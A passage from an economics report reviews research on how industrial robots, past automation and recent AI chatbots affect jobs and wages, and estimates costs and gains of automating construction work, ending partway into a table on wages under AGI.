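When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40 per cent smaller, but the effect on wages was about 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some of the lost jobs may have come back as wages in these areas kept falling. If so, the local economies reabsorbed some workers, but at lower pay.

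German regions did better than American ones. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. German firms added far more robots than American firms did, about 4.6 per thousand workers in the average region. Each robot reduced a region's manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs but added about 2 jobs in other sectors, so total employment hardly changed.

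These German figures are imprecise. The wider of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report for the overall effect runs from about four jobs lost per robot to nearly five gained. That range rules out a local loss of six jobs per robot, as in the United States, but not a smaller loss.

Most of the new German jobs were in services for other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained little, and the effect on construction was close to zero.

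Robots also explain only a modest part of the decline in German factory work. Manufacturing employment fell by about 17 per cent over the two decades, with regions weighted by size. Multiplying the average increase in robots by the estimated effect of each robot gives a fall of about 2 per cent, or an eighth of the total decline.

German factories adjusted to robots mostly by hiring fewer young people. Existing workers became more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new role, while many people who would once have started in a factory went into services instead. Young people in areas with more robots also became more likely to choose university over vocational training. Hiring fewer people was easier on existing workers than layoffs, although those who did have to leave their plants often lost earnings.

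Several things could explain the difference between the two countries. German law makes dismissals expensive, which gives firms a reason to retrain workers. Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced more workers in regions with weaker unions, and that the new service jobs came from robots in car factories rather than in other industries. German car makers export heavily, so they could expand when their costs fell. Japan also had large car exports, and its industries with cheaper robots hired more people, but it isn't clear how much the exports contributed.

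*Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) summarizes earlier research and describes the field as far from a consensus, with negative results for the United States and less clear ones for other countries. One study of six European countries, for example, found that robots reduced employment but not wages.

### Adding up industries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries instead of regions, using data from 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, but the share worked by less skilled workers fell.

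Comparing industries, like comparing towns, leaves out jobs that appear elsewhere. David Autor and Anna Salomons tried to count these jobs, using data on 28 industries in 18 rich countries from 1970 onwards. They measured technical progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which makes their study broader than the robot studies but less specific, since TFP can rise for reasons other than automation.

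In the economies studied, an industry that became more productive employed fewer people itself. But the industries that bought its products could expand because their supplies were cheaper, and the country as a whole had more income to spend. The jobs added in these ways outnumbered those the industry lost, so total employment rose.

Workers' share of income didn't recover as employment did. Industries that became more productive spent a smaller share of their income on workers, and Autor and Salomons found no offsetting rise in other industries. An economy can therefore replace all the jobs that machines eliminate while a growing share of its income goes to the owners of capital.

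If construction follows this pattern, most of the new jobs will appear in other industries, such as retail and manufacturing, which benefit from cheaper warehouses and factories. Few of those jobs will suit a bricklayer as well as bricklaying did, although some might pay as much.

### Why firms that buy robots often hire

Many firms that buy robots later hire more workers. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and their employment by about 10 per cent, while firms that didn't adopt them lost jobs.

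Robot makers like to see job gains at firms that adopt robots, but these gains are weak evidence about total employment. Suppose two contractors each employ 100 people and build 100 houses a year. One buys machines that reduce the labour needed for a house by 30 per cent, cuts its prices and sells 160 houses. It now needs 112 workers, so it can truthfully report 12 new jobs, but that figure leaves out any jobs lost at the other contractor.

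Buyers want slightly more houses at the lower price, say 210 in all instead of 200. The other contractor is left with 50 sales and needs only 50 workers. Together the two firms have lost 38 jobs, all at the firm without robots.

Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 increased employment faster than other firms, while their competitors shrank. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms in their data adopted robots, but these tended to be large. Across an industry, a 20-percentage-point rise in the share of employment at firms with robots was associated with a fall in total employment of about 1.6 per cent.

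Growing firms are also more likely to buy robots, so some of the hiring would have happened anyway. For both reasons, a contractor's statement that it has automated without cutting staff is weak evidence about the trade as a whole. The same applies to the construction surveys in which more firms had added staff because of AI than had cut staff.

A recent meta-analysis by Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic combined 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies. Researchers seem more likely to publish estimates that show a negative effect, particularly on wages. After correction for this bias, the average effect on both jobs and wages was close to zero.

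The average over many studies makes very large losses unlikely at the rate firms have adopted robots so far. But it omits the gains and losses that each study's comparison leaves out, and it combines countries like Germany, where total employment held up, with American areas where it fell.

### Did new work keep up with automation?

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo tracked tasks rather than particular machines. They asked how quickly automation was taking tasks away from American workers (displacement) and how quickly new ones were appearing (reinstatement).

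Neither displacement nor reinstatement appears in official statistics, so they inferred both from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers. They adjusted for wages and the cost of capital, which can also change this share. They counted any remaining fall in an industry's labour share over a five-year period as displacement and any rise as reinstatement, then added up the industries. The table shows the effect on total labour demand, measured as wages paid per head of population.

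| Effect on US labour demand, per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Total growth, including other effects | +2.5 | +1.3 |

In the first period, new tasks created almost exactly as much demand for labour as machines removed. In the second, machines displaced labour faster and new tasks reinstated it more slowly, leaving a gap of 0.35 per cent a year, or about a tenth of labour demand over thirty years.

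When an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the method measures only the net change, so both effects are probably larger than the estimates. A fall in labour's share can also have other causes, such as weaker unions or firms with more power over prices. The shift after 1987 is more credible than the exact figures.

Weak productivity growth, rather than faster automation, caused most of the slowdown in labour demand. The productivity effect fell by almost 0.9 percentage points a year, while displacement increased by only about 0.2 and reinstatement fell by about 0.1. American workers would have been much better off if the same amount of displacement had come from machines that raised productivity more.

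### Machines that save too little

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but hardly raises productivity. Self-service checkouts are an example. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers do part of the work, someone still has to watch the machines, and groceries barely get cheaper.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, or 600. Machines then take over some tasks and reduce the workers' share to 59 per cent. Output must now rise by 1.7 per cent for workers as a group to receive 600 again. If the machines cost nearly as much as the workers did, output might rise by 0.5 per cent to 1,005, and workers would receive about 593. If the machines are much cheaper and raise output by 4 per cent to 1,040, workers would receive about 614.

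Firms have no reason to consider this threshold. In the model in *Robots and Jobs*, they use a robot whenever it costs less than a worker, however small the saving. A larger saving increases the productivity effect but doesn't change the displacement. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace are therefore the most likely to hurt workers.

Many of today's construction robots are so-so by this standard. The students from Stanford and Lima found average savings less than half the 30 per cent that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for industrial robots. A painting robot as slow to pay for itself as Singapore's would hardly lower the price of a flat, but it would still take work from painters.

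Even a mediocre robot does no harm if it fills a vacancy. A mediocre machine may also become an excellent one as it gets cheaper, but neither possibility helps painters who lose work to the early models.

### Jobs that didn't exist in 1940

New tasks are hard to imagine in advance, which may be one reason people fear automation more than the record justifies. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured how many have appeared, using the US Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on their census forms, which is revised every decade. They looked for titles added since 1940, such as wind turbine technician, and estimated how many people worked in them.

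"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had types of job that didn't exist in 1940. Because machines and imports eliminated much work over that period, the United States could not have kept employment so high without these new jobs.

The figure is limited evidence that displaced workers found new work. A new title can describe a narrower version of an old job. The new jobs also built up over 78 years, nearly two working lives, so most of them went to people who had never held the old ones.

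The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced construction worker without a degree would have found it easier to move into the earlier jobs than the later ones.

Autor and his co-authors also used patents to separate inventions that help workers do their jobs from those that replace workers. New types of work appeared mainly where inventions helped workers or demand was growing. After 1980, automation reduced employment within occupations more than it had before, which fits the estimates of displacement and reinstatement.

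### AI and employment in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. It fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected it to gain about 90,000.

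Economists interpret these figures in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one. But hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work bought less than before, which is again odd if workers are scarce.

Displaced workers who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could also understate displacement. The employment rate avoids this problem. In November, 59.3 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The rate peaked at 64.7 per cent in 2000, but much of the decline since then comes from population ageing, and most of it happened before people began using AI chatbots.

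Construction gained 8,000 jobs in November and manufacturing gained 13,000. Rainey attributes these gains partly to investment in AI. So far, AI has probably created more work for builders than it has taken from them, because it requires new data centres.

National employment totals might hide job losses among particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. It compares occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in the first group relative to the second, after accounting for changes at each firm.

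The gap has since grown to 19 per cent in the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which covers millions of workers up to June. Experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

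This comparison is relative, like the one between the two towns. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the numbers change to 90 and 110. Nobody is out of work, but employment in exposed jobs is now 18 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their results as early warning signs rather than proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and rising interest rates.

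Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

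The two results may be compatible. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey also includes far fewer young workers than ADP's records do, so it could miss a moderate increase in unemployment.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used survey data to identify which Danish workers and employers use chatbots, instead of guessing from the type of job. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, workers who used chatbots earned about as much and worked about as many hours as similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out an average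 difference of more than 2 per cent.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. That is hard to explain if chatbots were doing the work of new recruits. Perhaps firms that had not adopted AI were already putting off hiring because they expected to need fewer people, or something other than AI may have caused the decline.

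Humlum and Vestergaard also found early signs of reinstatement. At workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots or invested in them, chatbots had created new tasks for about 17 per cent of users, such as checking what the AI had written, compared with 8 per cent at other workplaces. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then, so they provide little evidence of its effect in 2026. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), reports more recent evidence from France. Since the end of 2022, firms there have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively have not reduced total employment compared with other firms.

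Workers report little displacement. In a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 per cent had found a job that hadn't existed before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 per cent figure represents fewer than 40 people. It also leaves out young people who were never hired and so had no job to lose.

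*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an older study by the IMF economist Yueling Huang (not the Huang who wrote the housing study), is more negative. It found that American commuting zones that adopted more AI between 2010 and 2021 had larger falls in the share of people with jobs. Because the study compared commuting zones with each other, it doesn't capture any benefits that other areas shared. Nearly all of the AI in that period was also very different from today's.

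### How much of this applies to building sites?

Construction will probably change more slowly than offices, which have changed little in the several years since chatbots arrived. A firm can give every employee a chatbot in a day for a small monthly fee, whereas a contractor has to buy or rent each robot, move it to the site and train someone to use it.

The way firms adjust may carry over to construction. German factories with robots, and American and French employers in occupations exposed to AI, seem to have hired fewer young people while keeping most of their existing workers. Contractors could do the same by taking on fewer apprentices as older workers retire. Official figures might then show no displacement, even as people without degrees lost a route into well-paid work.

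Factory robots are a closer comparison because they do physical work, but firms adopted them slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots eliminated about 28,000 jobs a year across the United States between 1993 and 2007. If machines halved the labour needed for construction over 25 years, and the amount of building stayed the same, about 170,000 jobs would disappear each year, six times as many. Contractors hire more than 300,000 people in an ordinary month, so the economy could probably absorb these losses in a good year. It would be much harder in a recession, when construction activity falls sharply anyway.

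The source of new jobs could be a bigger problem. Factory robots arrived while services were growing, and in Germany the jobs that made up for the losses were mostly in business services. Some of those, such as IT support, are now among the occupations most exposed to AI. Cleaning and security still need people on site, but robots that can plaster walls could probably clean floors too. If machines become able to do construction work at about the same time as the jobs displaced builders would otherwise move into, the record of the past few decades will be too optimistic a guide.

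## What do displaced workers lose, and could the gains cover it?

A bricklayer who loses one job and soon finds another counts as reabsorbed, even if the new job pays a third less. To measure such losses, economists have to follow the same workers for years, usually through tax or census records.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare the earnings of men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with those of similar men who kept theirs. The displaced men were aged 50 or under and had worked for the same firm for at least three years. A mass layoff meant a lasting cut of at least 30 per cent in the workforce of a firm with 50 or more employees.

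Men who lost their jobs during an economic expansion fell behind by 25 per cent of their old pay in the first year, and were still about 10 per cent behind ten to twenty years later. Those who lost their jobs in a recession fell behind by 39 per cent at first and by 15 to 20 per cent in the long run.

The two economists then added up 20 years of losses, discounting them by 5 per cent a year because money lost later matters less. The total depends heavily on the state of the labour market when the layoff happens.

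| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Discounted loss, in years of previous pay |
|---|---:|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

Most people who lose a job return to work, so Davis and von Wachter think most of the earnings loss comes from lower hourly pay or shorter hours.

Firms may lay off their weaker workers first, which would make the estimated loss from a layoff too large. But comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms gave similar results. The choice of comparison group matters more, since adding people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller cuts reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter.

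The figures also leave out damage to health. Among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates were up to twice as high at first, and the long-run increase implies a loss of 1 to 1.5 years of life. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was unusually deep.

Construction workers may lose less than these men, since they often work for small firms and change employers frequently. But laid-off workers do better when they quickly find a stable job in their old industry, which would be hard for a bricklayer if machines were taking over bricklaying everywhere.

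### When an employer automates

Mass layoffs usually happen at firms in trouble, while a firm that buys machines may be doing well. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) therefore studied automation directly in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, using Dutch data on how much firms spent on it. The data cover construction and all other private industries except finance from 2000 to 2016.

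Firms tend to buy automation in bursts. The economists identified the years when a firm's spending on automation jumped, and compared its existing workers with workers at firms whose spending jumped later. Both groups worked for firms that automate, so other differences between firms are less likely to distort the comparison.

Bessen and colleagues found that, over five years, existing workers lost wages equal to 9 per cent of one year's earnings. They were more likely to leave the firm and worked fewer days, but their hourly or daily pay hardly changed. The losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms, which is a concern for construction, where most firms are small. Investment in computers caused no such losses.

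This loss is much smaller than the American figures, but it is an average over everyone at the firm, most of whom stayed. If one in ten workers left because of automation and they bore the whole loss, each would have lost 90 per cent of a year's pay over five years. Still, automation seems gentler than a mass layoff. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation affects workers more gradually and displaces far fewer of them.

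### What happened to telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, telephone companies installed dials and mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the US network, which let callers connect themselves. A smaller city typically switched all at once, but different cities switched in different years. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

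In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to study the women who lost their jobs and the younger women who came after them. They compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Many women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in successive censuses.

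When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, and nearly 2 per cent of young women's jobs disappeared at once. Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to work as before. More of them took secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or food service jobs, which paid less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed such workers. The limited wage data show no large fall in young women's pay, although the recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Great Depression.

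The women who had already been operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators in cities that hadn't switched. Former operators of all ages in the affected cities who were still working had moved to occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of operators elsewhere.

These losses probably understate what builders would face. Only 41 per cent of all the women in the comparison were working ten years later, so many operators would soon have left their jobs anyway. A bricklayer of 40 who expects to work until 65 is more like the older operators.

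AT&T, the dominant telephone company, took nearly a century to automate switching nationwide because almost everything else it did depended on its operators, according to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Tasks on a building site are also interdependent. If a bricklaying robot requires different scaffolding, deliveries and drawings, builders may adopt it slowly enough for retirements to absorb much of the displacement.

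### The handloom weavers

British handloom weavers are the classic example of workers the economy failed to reabsorb. Machine spinning had made them prosperous, but their wages then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that weavers earned an average of 240 old pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820.

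Weavers stayed in the trade as their pay fell. Their number rose from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and at least 200,000 were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. Some disliked the discipline of factory work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the lack of other jobs in Lancashire mattered more, because spinning already used machines and the cotton factories did not grow fast enough before 1820 to employ the weavers.

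The power loom can explain only part of the early collapse. Britain had just 14,150 power looms in 1820. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016), a power loom of that time wove about as fast as a good handloom weaver, though factories worked longer hours. These looms could therefore have done the work of perhaps 25,000 weavers, about a tenth of the total. High wages in earlier years had also drawn many people into weaving, which was easy to learn, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars caused further disruption. The power loom is a much better explanation for the collapse after 1820, since there were at least 100,000 power looms by 1833 and they were faster.

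Builders were among the people who did well in this period. Allen calculates that weavers and building labourers in Lancashire earned similar wages around 1770, but that by the mid-nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much. Better-paid work existed, but it took decades for the weavers, or more often their children, to move into it.

### Did wages pause for everyone?

Robert Allen also argues that British workers in general waited decades to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), he reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

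In his explanation, new technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose at the expense of wages and rents. Factory owners saved and invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to keep up with output.

Other historians dispute the numbers. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35 per cent. Allen finds Clark's figures for wages and output unconvincing.

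The most damaging objection comes from *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022), because it accepts Allen's wage data. Using newer output estimates, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840. With Allen's own price index, real wages rose by 18 per cent instead of 12, so they still grew more slowly than output per worker, but the gap was smaller.

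Part of the remaining gap arose because the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought, which has little to do with employers keeping the gains. Suppose a mill doubles its output of cloth per worker, but the price of cloth halves. The mill earns no more per worker than before, so it can't pay more for long. Its workers benefit from cheaper cloth only when they buy it, and they spend most of their wages on food and rent. British cloth became much cheaper in this way, and foreigners bought a lot of it. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, instead of what workers bought, labour's share of national income rises slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners.

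Crafts attributes slow wage growth to slow productivity growth. In the half-century after 1770, output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in total, while the population grew unusually fast. This explanation seems more convincing than a general transfer of income from workers to factory owners, at least before 1820. But people in a trade that machines take over can still lose badly, since average wages could rise while weavers became destitute.

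### Places that competed with China

Local job markets also adjusted slowly after Chinese imports surged in the 1990s and 2000s. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American commuting zones whose factories competed with these imports to others whose factories mostly didn't. Import growth levelled off around 2010, but the share of people with jobs was still lower in the exposed areas in 2019.

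Later research followed individual workers and found much the same pattern as for the telephone operators. After 2010, the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered, but the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went mainly to young adults and immigrants. Few former factory workers took them. Most stayed in the same area as they grew older and did not make up their lost earnings.

Import competition differs from automation because it removes production as well as jobs. When an American factory loses its customers to a Chinese one, its electricians, managers and local suppliers also lose work. A factory that automates keeps producing and still needs many of these people. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found signs of this difference when they compared the two directly. Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall, while areas with many routine jobs that computers could do shifted towards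 better-paid and worse-paid work without a net loss.

Automated construction is also unlikely to devastate particular towns, because builders work almost everywhere and the building has to happen locally. But if painters lose work in every city at once, moving won't help them.

### A balance sheet

Suppose machines replace 1 million construction workers, who each earn $70,000 a year and cost their employers $90,000 including taxes and benefits. If the machines do the same work for 20 per cent less than the employers were paying, builders and their customers save $18,000 a year for each worker replaced, or $18 billion a year in total.

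If the saving lasts 20 years and is discounted in the same way as the losses, it is worth about 13.1 times the yearly amount, or $235.5 billion. If unemployment is below 5 per cent, each displaced worker loses 1.06 years of pay, or $74,200, and together they lose $74.2 billion. The gains then exceed the losses by about $161 billion, assuming, as in the earlier example of the ten bricklayers, that wages reflect what people produce.

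The table shows the gain minus the workers' losses, in billions of dollars over 20 years, for different values of the saving and the unemployment rate.

| Saving from using machines | Unemployment below 5% | Unemployment 6–7% | Unemployment 8% or more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | −15 | −52 | −139 |
| 10% | +44 | +7 | −80 |
| 20% | +161 | +125 | +38 |
| 30% | +279 | +243 | +156 |

The gains start to cover workers' losses when machines save about 6 per cent of the cost of labour if unemployment is low, about 9 per cent if it is moderate, and about 17 per cent in a deep recession. The ten construction robots that students from Stanford and Lima studied saved an average of 13 per cent. If that were the saving on labour, the gains would cover the losses at November 2026's unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, but not in a deep recession.

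Whether the gains cover the losses depends less on the total number of displaced workers than on how many people lose their jobs for each job that machines take over. This is because gains and losses both double if machines take over twice as many jobs. If half of the jobs fall vacant through retirement, the saving needed to break even halves, to about 3 per cent in a strong labour market and 8 per cent in a slump. If each displaced builder's reduced spending puts someone else out of work too, the saving needed doubles, to 13 per cent in a strong labour market and 34 per cent in a slump.

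Very large layoffs would also make each worker's loss bigger. If 4 million builders lost their jobs at once, the US unemployment rate would rise from 4 to over 6 per cent. On the American figures, the average loss would then rise from $74,200 to about $110,600.

The same national gain can require displacing very different numbers of workers, depending on how much the machines save. A 1 per cent rise in construction productivity adds roughly $14 billion a year to GDP, worth about $183 billion over 20 years. Machines that cost nothing could produce that gain by replacing about 156,000 workers, but machines that save only 10 per cent of the labour cost would have to replace about 1.6 million. A gain of $183 billion would cover the losses of up to 2.5 million workers when unemployment is low, but only 930,000 in a slump. It would therefore cover the losses in every case except when the machines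 that save 10 per cent are introduced in a slump.

These calculations may understate the machines' benefits, because machines usually get cheaper with time and could go on saving money for more than 20 years. They also leave out any extra building that lower prices bring about. But they don't count illness and early death among displaced workers either. Suppose each worker displaced in a slump loses a year of life, as in Pennsylvania, and a year of life is valued at $100,000, which is well below the values that American government agencies use. The machines would then have to save about 25 per cent to break even, instead of 17.

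### Who would pay the compensation?

If the gains from automation exceed the losses, it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

With machines that save 30 per cent, fully compensating each displaced builder would take about a fifth of the gains when unemployment is low and just over half in a slump. A government would have to raise the money from home buyers, building firms, robot makers and, in cities that restrict building, landowners. It would also have to decide who counts as displaced. A school-leaver whom the firm would once have hired is harder to identify than a plasterer who loses a job when the robot arrives.

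Existing benefits cover only part of the loss. Davis and von Wachter point out that even Germany's generous unemployment insurance replaces only a modest share of what displaced workers lose. Benefits also made up for only part of the Dutch workers' lost wages. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that in the American areas that competed with China, a given rise in imports reduced yearly wage income by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per person.

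Anders Humlum used records linking workers, firms and robots to model who gained and lost from industrial robots in Denmark. His model allows for workers changing occupation over time. He estimates that robots raised average real wages by 0.8 per cent but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5 to 6 per cent. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones had time to move into technical jobs. This matches what Feigenbaum and Gross found for telephone operators.

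Compensation would have been affordable on these figures. If production workers received 5 per cent of all wages, for example, their losses would equal about 0.3 per cent of the national wage bill, and everyone else's gains about 1.1 per cent. Full compensation would then have taken roughly a quarter of the winners' gains. Humlum also used the model to test a temporary tax on robots, which slowed their spread but was a costly and ineffective way to help production workers.

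### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when people take a new job at lower pay. The United States has tried it for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. If the new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the government covered half of the fall in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the scheme with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over the next four years. The economists estimate that the scheme paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and spent less on unemployment benefits.

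This is good value for money, but it falls far short of full compensation. A bricklayer whose pay drops from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year and reach the $10,000 limit after 16 months. The average loss for someone on $60,000 is about $64,000 even when unemployment is low, so the payments would cover less than a sixth of it. A scheme for millions of people might also work less well, because they would compete for the same jobs. Congress let the trade programme's authority to admit new groups of workers expire in July 2022.

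Retraining could recover more if it taught skills that employers wanted. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that a year at a community college raised displaced men's long-term earnings by about 9 per cent and displaced women's by about 13 per cent. A 9 per cent increase would give the bricklayer on $45,000 about $4,000 more a year, just over a quarter of the fall in pay, after a year spent mostly studying instead of earning.

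Programmes that train people for specific jobs in one industry, often with employers' help, have done better. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent in the year after training. One programme, WorkAdvance, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per person. Even a 12 per cent rise on earnings of $45,000 would add $5,400 a year, so the training could pay for itself in less than two years if the gain lasted.

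Displaced builders might not gain as much, though. The programmes mostly served people with low earnings and little experience, and they screened out many applicants. A bricklayer with 20 years' experience starts from a higher wage and has fewer working years left to use a new skill. Training for a trade where employers already struggle to hire, such as electrical work, looks most promising. But most people in their fifties would find it hard to live on an apprentice's pay for the years it takes to qualify.

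## What happens to wages if machines can do nearly all physical work?

Displaced workers find new jobs as long as some work still needs people. But growth compounds fastest when no necessary work needs people, because a fixed number of workers would eventually limit it. This is a tension in the optimists' case, since automating more tasks lets the economy grow faster but makes it harder for a displaced bricklayer to find other work.

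The past is a poor guide here. New tasks have often replaced old ones, but they went to people because machines couldn't do them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that machines with every human ability could do the new tasks too. Wages would then depend on what it costs to use a machine instead of a person.

### Why wages might stop growing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would settle if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any job. He assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit and that enough of it can do every kind of work, although some kinds need far more than others. For physical work, he also counts the energy that machines use.

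Restrepo defines bottleneck work more strictly than this report has so far. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His examples include producing energy and sheltering people, so much of construction would qualify. He calls other work supplementary. It may include hospitality and the arts, because the economy could keep growing with the same number of hotels and concerts.

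If only people put up buildings while computers produce more and more of everything else, buildings become relatively scarce and each additional one becomes more valuable. Eventually a building is worth more than the computing power a machine would need to build it, and firms automate construction. Supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, may never become valuable enough to automate, so people might keep doing it.

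Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, hiring a person saves a firm a fixed amount of computing power, so no firm will pay a worker more than that computing power costs. Adding more computers then raises output but not wages.

To see this in numbers, take an economy with 100 workers and two tasks, designing and building:

Output = 2 × √(design × building)

Without machines, 50 people do each task, output is 100 and each worker earns 1. Suppose one unit of computing power can design as much as one worker, but it takes four units to build as much as one worker. All 100 people move into building, where they save the most computing power. With 400 units of computing power doing the design, output is 2 × √(400 × 100) = 400. Half of that goes to the workers, so each earns 2.

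If the economy gets more computing power than this, it becomes worthwhile to use some of it for building. Each worker still saves four units of computing power, and each unit adds 0.5 to output, so the wage stays at 2. The table compares this with an economy in which machines can never build.

| Computing power | Output if machines can build | Wage | Workers' share | Output if they can't | Wage | Workers' share |
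|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% | 400 | 2 | 50% |
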